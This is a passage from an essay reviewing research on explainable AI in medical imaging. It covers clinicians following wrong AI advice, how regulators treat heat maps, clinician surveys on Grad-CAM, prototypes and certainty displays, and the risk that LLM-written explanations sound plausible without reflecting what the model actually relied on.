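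In the mammography study, radiologists spent an average of 79 seconds on each mammogram overall. Those who rejected wrong advice and chose the right category averaged 89 seconds, while those who followed the AI to a category that was too high averaged 113. Extra time may be a sign of difficulty as much as of careful checking, so giving clinicians more time wouldn't necessarily stop them from following wrong advice.

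Even a clinician with enough time has to interpret the map and then decide how much weight to give it relative to the score, which may have more influence. In Jungmann and colleagues' small study of breast findings, *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, radiologists' willingness to change a diagnosis depended most on the AI's stated certainty. Heat maps improved accuracy only when combined with this certainty rating. In Jabbour and colleagues' trial, the biased model's odd heat maps always came with a high score, which encouraged clinicians to accept predictions that the maps should have led them to question.

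None of these experiments separates the mechanisms, which might all operate at once. Changing the display to reduce one could worsen another. For example, showing the map before the AI's diagnosis might prevent clinicians from using the map to confirm that diagnosis, but it would still direct their attention to one place.

### What the rules assume

Some regulators have treated explanations as a way for clinicians to catch an AI's mistakes. According to the University of Michigan, US FDA guidance as of 2023 called on developers to make the logic of AI models as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review the reasoning. Jabbour and colleagues say that regulators called for explanations to mitigate models' errors before anyone had established whether this worked.

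US law gives the clinician's review a similar role. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision-support software isn't regulated as a medical device if professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely primarily on them. The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support explains how the agency applies this test. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify for the exemption, so a chest radiograph classifier is still regulated as a device if it shows a heat map.

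Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. The high-risk category includes AI that needs outside certification as a medical device, as most diagnostic imaging software does.

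These duties don't yet apply to such devices. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products already regulated under other EU laws, including medical devices.

The Act doesn't require heat maps, but a manufacturer that relied on one to meet its oversight duty would need evidence that clinicians can use it to recognise wrong output. In Jabbour and colleagues' trial, most of the loss in accuracy from biased predictions remained even when the maps highlighted bone or fat. The experiments with geneticists, radiologists and radiographers also found no clear improvement on wrong predictions, although they were too small to rule one out. Software hasn't done much better at detecting errors from where the map highlights.

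There is also little evidence that awareness of automation bias is enough to prevent it. In their second experiment, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues showed some radiologists a video about the pitfalls and limitations of medical AI before they read the mammograms. Others saw a video about its benefits, a video about both, or no video. The groups didn't differ significantly in their errors. One short video is weak training, and longer practice with an AI's actual mistakes might work better. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* suggests that a short briefing on a system's benefits and limits could have prevented some physicians from giving in to unsafe advice, but its simulation didn't test this.

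According to AuntMinnie, Jabbour and colleagues conclude that clinicians may not be able to act as a safeguard against flawed AI. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that researchers should focus on finding biased behaviour in models before they are used on patients.

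## What clinicians make of heat maps and of other explanations

Clinicians often like heat maps that do little to improve their accuracy. A clinician may rate a heat map highly because she likes how it looks, because she thinks she understands it, or because she does understand it. A questionnaire can detect the first two, but testing whether she understands it requires a task with a right answer, such as predicting whether the classifier's output probability will fall when someone covers the red area.

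### Favourable ratings

In *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging* (2024), Ihongbe, Fouad and colleagues showed Grad-CAM and LIME maps to 26 clinicians, eight of them radiologists. The maps came from two programs, one that detects pneumonia on chest radiographs and one that detects COVID-19 on CT. Twenty clinicians rated Grad-CAM positively for usefulness, 22 rated it positively for comprehensibility, and 19 preferred it to LIME.

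The paper counted any score of 3 or more out of 5 as positive, including the neutral score of 3. Of the 22 positive ratings for Grad-CAM's comprehensibility, 13 were 3s and only nine were 4s or 5s. (The paper also reports five ratings below 3, which makes 27 ratings from 26 people.) Half the clinicians said the colours made the scan harder to read, and some complaints concerned colour blindness. After seeing the maps, 11 said they trusted AI more, 12 weren't sure, and three said their trust hadn't changed.

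Ihongbe and colleagues also asked clinicians about their confidence in the maps, defining confidence partly as how truthfully an explanation reflects the model's decision process. Nine clinicians were confident and seven were not. Nobody can judge that truthfulness by looking at the overlay, so the answers probably reflect how plausible the maps looked.

In *Visual explanations for polyp detection* (2024), Hicks, Storås and colleagues surveyed 54 medical respondents from eight countries. Respondents looked at ten images of the bowel, each with a program's prediction and two explanations, one from Grad-CAM and one from SHAP. The program gave a wrong prediction with high confidence on two of the images. When asked which explanation would be useful in practice, 30 respondents chose Grad-CAM, three chose SHAP and 14 wanted both.

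The doctors agreed poorly about which explanation was more helpful for a given image, so the result is a less clear win for Grad-CAM than it looks. Their agreement was 0.049 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another statistic in the paper, 0.794, is much higher because it describes the reliability of the average over all 54 people. The corresponding figure for a single doctor is 0.067.

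Many of the reasons doctors gave for preferring Grad-CAM were about finding the polyp, so they seem to have judged the maps by how well they located it. One doctor liked Grad-CAM because its red area mostly matched the lesion's location. Hicks and colleagues object that the maps are meant to explain a prediction, not to detect anything, and they suspect that the preference rested on something more superficial than an understanding of what each map conveys.

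### Radiologists and surgeons who were unimpressed

Seven radiologists were much more critical in Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025), *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*. The program looks for signs of distal myopathy, a group of inherited muscle disorders, on MRI. The radiologists, mostly residents and clinical researchers, examined five heat maps. They complained of red areas outside the relevant anatomy and described maps as "very broad and generic". None agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant or misleading areas. Five said they distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust.

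The classifier was right on about 95% of images in cross-validation. But the maps did badly on a test of faithfulness, in which blurring the hottest parts of the muscle images first affected the output, on average, almost exactly as much as blurring the coldest parts first. So the radiologists had good reason to be suspicious of the maps, but perhaps less reason to be suspicious of the classifier. A bad explanation might make users trust a good program less, but this study can't establish that, because all the reported trust ratings were collected after the radiologists had seen the maps.

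Gulum and colleagues (2024) gave ten radiologists several kinds of explanation for lesions detected on prostate MRI. The title of their paper refers to radiologists' poor ratings of such methods, and Ud Din and colleagues report that these radiologists found the heat maps hard to interpret.

Surgeons have compared heat maps with a wider range of displays. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) surveyed 47 neurosurgeons about a program that outlines structures during surgery on the pituitary gland, which lies close to the carotid arteries. Each surgeon saw the same still image with five different additions to the outlines, in random order, and rated each addition from 1 to 5 on five questions. They then ranked the five additions and the plain outlines together.

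| Addition to the outlines | What it showed | Mean rating | Ranked significantly above plain outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty map | How sure the program was at each place | 4.18 | Yes |
| Certainty score | A percentage for each structure | 4.08 | Yes |
| Scene similarity score | How closely the scene matched the training images | 3.80 | Yes |
| Nearest neighbours | Two similar training images | 3.68 | No |
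| Heat map | Which regions mattered most to the program | 3.62 | No |

Surgeons rated the heat map lowest, but its rating of 3.62 was still well above the midpoint of 3. If Khan and colleagues had tested only the heat map, they could have reported that surgeons approved of it. Ihongbe's and Hicks's surveys compared one attribution method with another, so neither could show how a heat map compares with a quite different kind of display.

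One surgeon pointed out that the heat map showed which areas the program relied on but not how confident it was. Another complained that the map highlighted the most obvious anatomy and neglected the transitional areas, which are the most dangerous in surgery. The second comment applies to an illustration rather than a model's output, because Khan and colleagues drew all five displays by hand, with invented values, to test the ideas behind them.

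### Feeling that one understands

At least one doctor in the polyp survey misread an explanation, even though every participant had received an introduction to both methods beforehand. The SHAP overlay used one colour for regions that supported the program's prediction and another for regions that opposed it. The doctor suggested swapping the colours, so that red would mean disease and green healthy tissue. But when the program predicts "no polyp", the regions that support the prediction look healthy, so the colours can't have a fixed medical meaning.

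A misunderstanding like this is discovered only if the person happens to write it down. Someone who had read the colours the same way and liked them would have given a high score for understanding. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study that compared clinicians' ratings of their own understanding with their results on a test of it, and found that the ratings were higher.

Self-rated understanding can also be low when an explanation is harmless or even helpful. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) compared AI advice with the Centor score, a short checklist doctors already use for sore throats. It reports an average self-rated understanding of 5.20 for the checklist and 4.82 for AI advice explained by examples, a significant difference. Yet according to its title, the AI support improved accuracy. Clinicians may have felt they understood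 the checklist better simply because they already knew it.

In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (2026), clinicians rated whether explanations had improved their understanding of a model. On this measure, again self-reported, attribution scored 0.74, counterfactuals 0.55 and rules 0.52, where a positive number means agreement. Attribution's lead was statistically significant but small compared with the variation between answers, which had standard deviations of about 1.

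### What radiologists ask for

For *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave a 30-question survey to 26 radiologists and 20 residents at one university's hospitals. Of these respondents, 96% said they point to important imaging features when explaining a diagnosis to a colleague. Similarly, 86% of radiologists with more than ten years' experience said a model should base its predictions on relevant features, including quantitative ones, and 79% wanted heat maps, compared with 70% and 65% of residents.

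Radiologists still want to know where a feature is, which a heat map shows, but they also want to know what it is. For the patient with the cough, a radiologist might want the program to report a white area with blurred edges, its size, and how it counted towards pneumonia.

The experienced radiologists also wanted explanations that used the standard scoring systems of their field, such as BI-RADS for breast imaging. Again 86% chose this, compared with none of the residents, which is strange because trainees have to learn the same systems. The experienced group had only about 14 members, so 86% is about 12 people, and I wouldn't base a product's design on the difference.

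Thirty-three of the 46 respondents said they consult similar cases at least sometimes. When they were asked how they would evaluate the model's output, its performance came first, its confidence second, and the quality of the explanation third. Ketabi and colleagues didn't treat confidence as a form of explanation when they designed the survey, but they say future work should.

Some of the answers conflict. Forty-two participants called explainability a prerequisite for trust, yet most also said that a model as good as a radiologist could enter their workflow without it. Twenty-six said they would examine the explanation if the model contradicted their diagnosis. Only half of the experienced radiologists thought an explainable model would be better at revealing bias, and the other half were unsure. Participants were predicting their own behaviour, and most had little experience of machine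 learning. The experiments on wrong advice give reason to doubt that examining the explanation would stop them from following a model that is wrong.

Ketabi and colleagues suggest refining explanations until they overlap as much as possible with the areas radiologists mark. This would make the maps more popular, but if developers adjusted only the map and not the classifier, the map could hide the classifier's reliance on a shortcut. Ketabi and colleagues do list fidelity as a separate requirement, and they propose testing it by altering the highlighted feature.

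### Similar cases and prototypes

A program can explain a prediction by showing images from past patients. The simplest version represents each image by the numbers in one of the network's late layers, then finds the training images whose numbers are closest to those of the new patient's image. For the patient with the cough, it might display three old radiographs, all from people with confirmed pneumonia. A radiologist can compare these with the new image using skills she already has.

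But the program selects images by its own measure of similarity. If the network had learned to rely on the marker in the corner, the closest images would tend to come from the same hospital, where pneumonia was common. The radiologist would see three cases of pneumonia and assume that the lungs had matched. One of Khan's surgeons made this objection to the scene similarity score, saying that scenes the model rates as similar are not necessarily similar. Others worried that even small differences between similar-looking scenes can matter greatly in an operation. The surgeons ranked the two neighbouring images last.

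There is some evidence that similar cases can help, including the small rise in accuracy mentioned earlier. In their review, Ud Din and colleagues also associate explanations by example or by named concepts with better objective results and more favourable opinions. This association is worth investigating further, but it rests on the same mixed evidence as the review's other comparisons.

A prototype network builds the comparison into the prediction. During training it learns a set of prototypes, which are small parts of training images. It then compares parts of the new image with each prototype and adds up the results:

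class score = Σⱼ (weight of prototype *j* × similarity to prototype *j*)

The explanation shows the new image and the prototypes side by side, with the matching areas marked. The program computes its score from these similarities, so the comparisons on the screen are the ones it used. This is an advantage over attribution methods applied afterwards. But the display doesn't show in what respect two areas are alike, so the clinician has to guess whether the program matched a shape, a texture or the overall brightness.

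### Ten clinicians and the age of a fetus

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, tested a prototype network at the University of Oxford with nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar. The participants estimated a fetus's age from an ultrasound image of its head. They would normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, but here they had to judge by eye, which nobody is trained to do.

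The clinicians assessed 65 images at each of three stages, at least a day apart. They worked alone at the first stage, saw the model's estimate at the second, and saw both the estimate and its explanation at the third. The explanation combined prototype comparisons with heat maps. The full model had 65 prototypes, far too many to show a clinician, so Nicolson and colleagues removed the weaker connections. Four prototypes then accounted for 80% of the model's reasoning on average, compared with 42% without this step.

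The average error was 23.5 days without help, 15.7 days with the model's estimate and 14.3 days with both the estimate and the explanation. Only the first improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.008, compared with p = 0.6 for the second). A rough 95% interval for the second, calculated from the ten individual changes, runs from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. The explanation always came last, so practice could account for some of the gain.

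Six participants did better at the third stage and four did worse. The table shows five of them and how often their estimates fell within the model's two-week range.

| Change in error at the third stage | Agreement with the model, before and after explanations | What the participant said about the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 days better | 49%, then 98% | They improved trust and understanding |
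| 7.1 days better | 29%, then 37% | They showed where to look, but were sometimes completely off |
| 1.1 days better | 100%, then 100% | They helped in estimation |
| 0.4 days worse | 100%, then 100% | Not very useful, since proven accuracy is explanation enough |
| 4.4 days worse | 97%, then 69% | They made the participant lose interest in the model's opinion |

The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so agreeing with it more was usually a good idea. The first participant in the table went from agreeing half the time to agreeing nearly always, and improved a great deal. Agreeing more doesn't require understanding the explanation, and a picture that merely looked impressive could have had the same effect. The last participant found the explanations off-putting, stopped revealing the model's estimates, and got worse.

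The third participant's answer illustrates why opinions need checking. This person said the explanations had helped, although every one of their estimates had agreed with the model before the explanations appeared. The participant whose estimates worsened the most, by 4.6 days, wrote that it was interesting to see how the AI had reached its conclusion.

Across the whole group, people who found the explanations helpful tended to improve more (r = −0.74 between helpfulness and the change in error). Nothing Nicolson and colleagues knew beforehand, including age, experience and attitude to AI, predicted who would benefit. They suspect that some people struggled because the explanations relied on visual resemblance, while sonographers think in measurements and landmarks. One participant complained that the boxes marked the back of the skull in one image and the frontal bone in another. None of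 the ten had used heat maps to analyse images before.

Nicolson and colleagues also checked whether participants relied on the model at the right times. They counted reliance as appropriate if a participant moved towards the model's estimate when it was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate, or didn't when it was further away. The share of appropriate reliance rose from 65.8% to 69.2%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.3). Confidence rose slightly but significantly, but willingness to use such programs in practice fell from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5 over the study.

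I wouldn't conclude from ten people that explanations harm four clinicians in ten. Estimates made by eye vary from day to day, and no comparison group repeated the task without explanations. But prototypes have to meet the same standard as heat maps, and they didn't produce a clear gain in this test either.

### Named signs, and evidence on both sides

A concept-based program estimates signs that radiologists have names for and links its prediction to them. For the patient with the cough, a simple version might estimate how strongly three signs are present, each from 0 to 1, and then calculate the class score:

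s = −1 + 2 × (dense white area) + 1 × (air-filled airways visible within it) − 0.5 × (enlarged heart)

With estimates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the score is −1 + 1.8 + 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.5, which gives the probability of 0.82. The radiologist can see how much each sign counted. If she disagrees that the heart is slightly enlarged, she can set that sign to 0, which raises the probability to 0.83.

Explanations based on findings such as "dense white area" come closest to what the radiologists in Ketabi's survey asked for. However, the program still has to estimate those findings from the pixels, and it could do so partly from the hospital's marker in the corner of the image. The user would then see a plausible medical reason for a prediction that depended on the hospital. Editing out the marker and checking whether the estimate changes would reveal this problem, as it would for an ordinary classifier.

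In Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues' mammography experiment, radiologists mostly ignored the bar charts of features, which suggests that clinicians may say they want features and then not read them. The charts were invented, though, so the experiment didn't test a working concept-based program.

Another proposal is to show the evidence against a diagnosis, which an ordinary Grad-CAM map leaves out, as well as the evidence for it. The SHAP maps in the polyp survey did this, and it was one of the things doctors disliked about them. They called the maps confusing, messy and hard to interpret. One doctor found them harder to understand but said that "after a while you get a hang of it". The patchwork of superpixels was probably partly to blame, so a sentence or a list of signs for and against the diagnosis might work better than two colours over the same image.

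Only 33% of participants in Ketabi's survey chose counterfactual images, the least popular option. But participants were choosing from a list, and "counterfactual explanations" is an unappealing phrase to anyone who hasn't seen an example. The result is better evidence of demand for such images than of how well they work.

### Certainty displays

The surgeons liked best the displays that showed how certain the program was. Certainty isn't an explanation in the usual sense, but it may be better to ask for, since in Chapagai and colleagues' study the decision margin detected wrong flags better than the position of the heat did.

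Surgeons liked the certainty map because it marked the boundaries where they should take extra care or check with another instrument, though some found it too cluttered to use during an operation. The percentages were quicker to read, but people were unsure what to do with them. One asked, "is 75% certain good enough to allow you to drill next to carotid?" Another expected to accept 80% if the other structures scored in the 60s and to reject it if they scored in the 90s. That would be a mistake, since the risk of drilling in one place doesn't depend on how sure the program is about another.

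These opinions concern certainty figures that someone typed into a slide. Figures from a real program may be badly calibrated, and may not measure what the surgeon assumes. Khan and colleagues explain that a score averaged from a program's output probabilities measures how ambiguous the scene is to the program, not how familiar it is. A program can therefore give a high certainty score to a view unlike anything in its training images. Methods that assess familiarity often need to run the network several times for each frame of video, which is difficult in real time.

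Khan and colleagues cite follow-up studies in simulated surgery which suggest that certainty displays may improve both performance and the match between trust and accuracy. These studies are better evidence than a preference, though their results may not hold in an operating theatre.

### Written explanations

Fifteen of Ihongbe's 26 clinicians wanted text to accompany the maps, and language models can now supply it. *Explainable neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence for automated interpretation of corneal topography* (2026) used DeepSeek and GPT-5.3 to write reports on corneal topography, which maps the shape of the front of the eye. The program checked for keratoconus, a disease in which the cornea thins and bulges. Two senior specialists rated 20 of the reports, giving average scores of 4.8 out of 5 for logical clarity, 4.7 for traceable reasoning and 4.8 for clinical usefulness.

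These ratings are far higher than any heat map received in the surveys above. But the two specialists had also set the correct diagnoses for the study, so they were partly judging whether the reports agreed with their own diagnoses. The ratings don't show whether another doctor would diagnose more accurately with the reports, or would notice when a report was wrong.

A plausible but unfaithful explanation is, if anything, more dangerous as text than as a heat map, because a heat map at least looks vague. A language model could write that a white area with blurred edges in the lower lung supports pneumonia. That sentence could be medically sound and true of the patient's radiograph even if the score came from the marker in the corner. Rating the explanation for traceable reasoning can't reveal this, but removing the marker and running the program again could.
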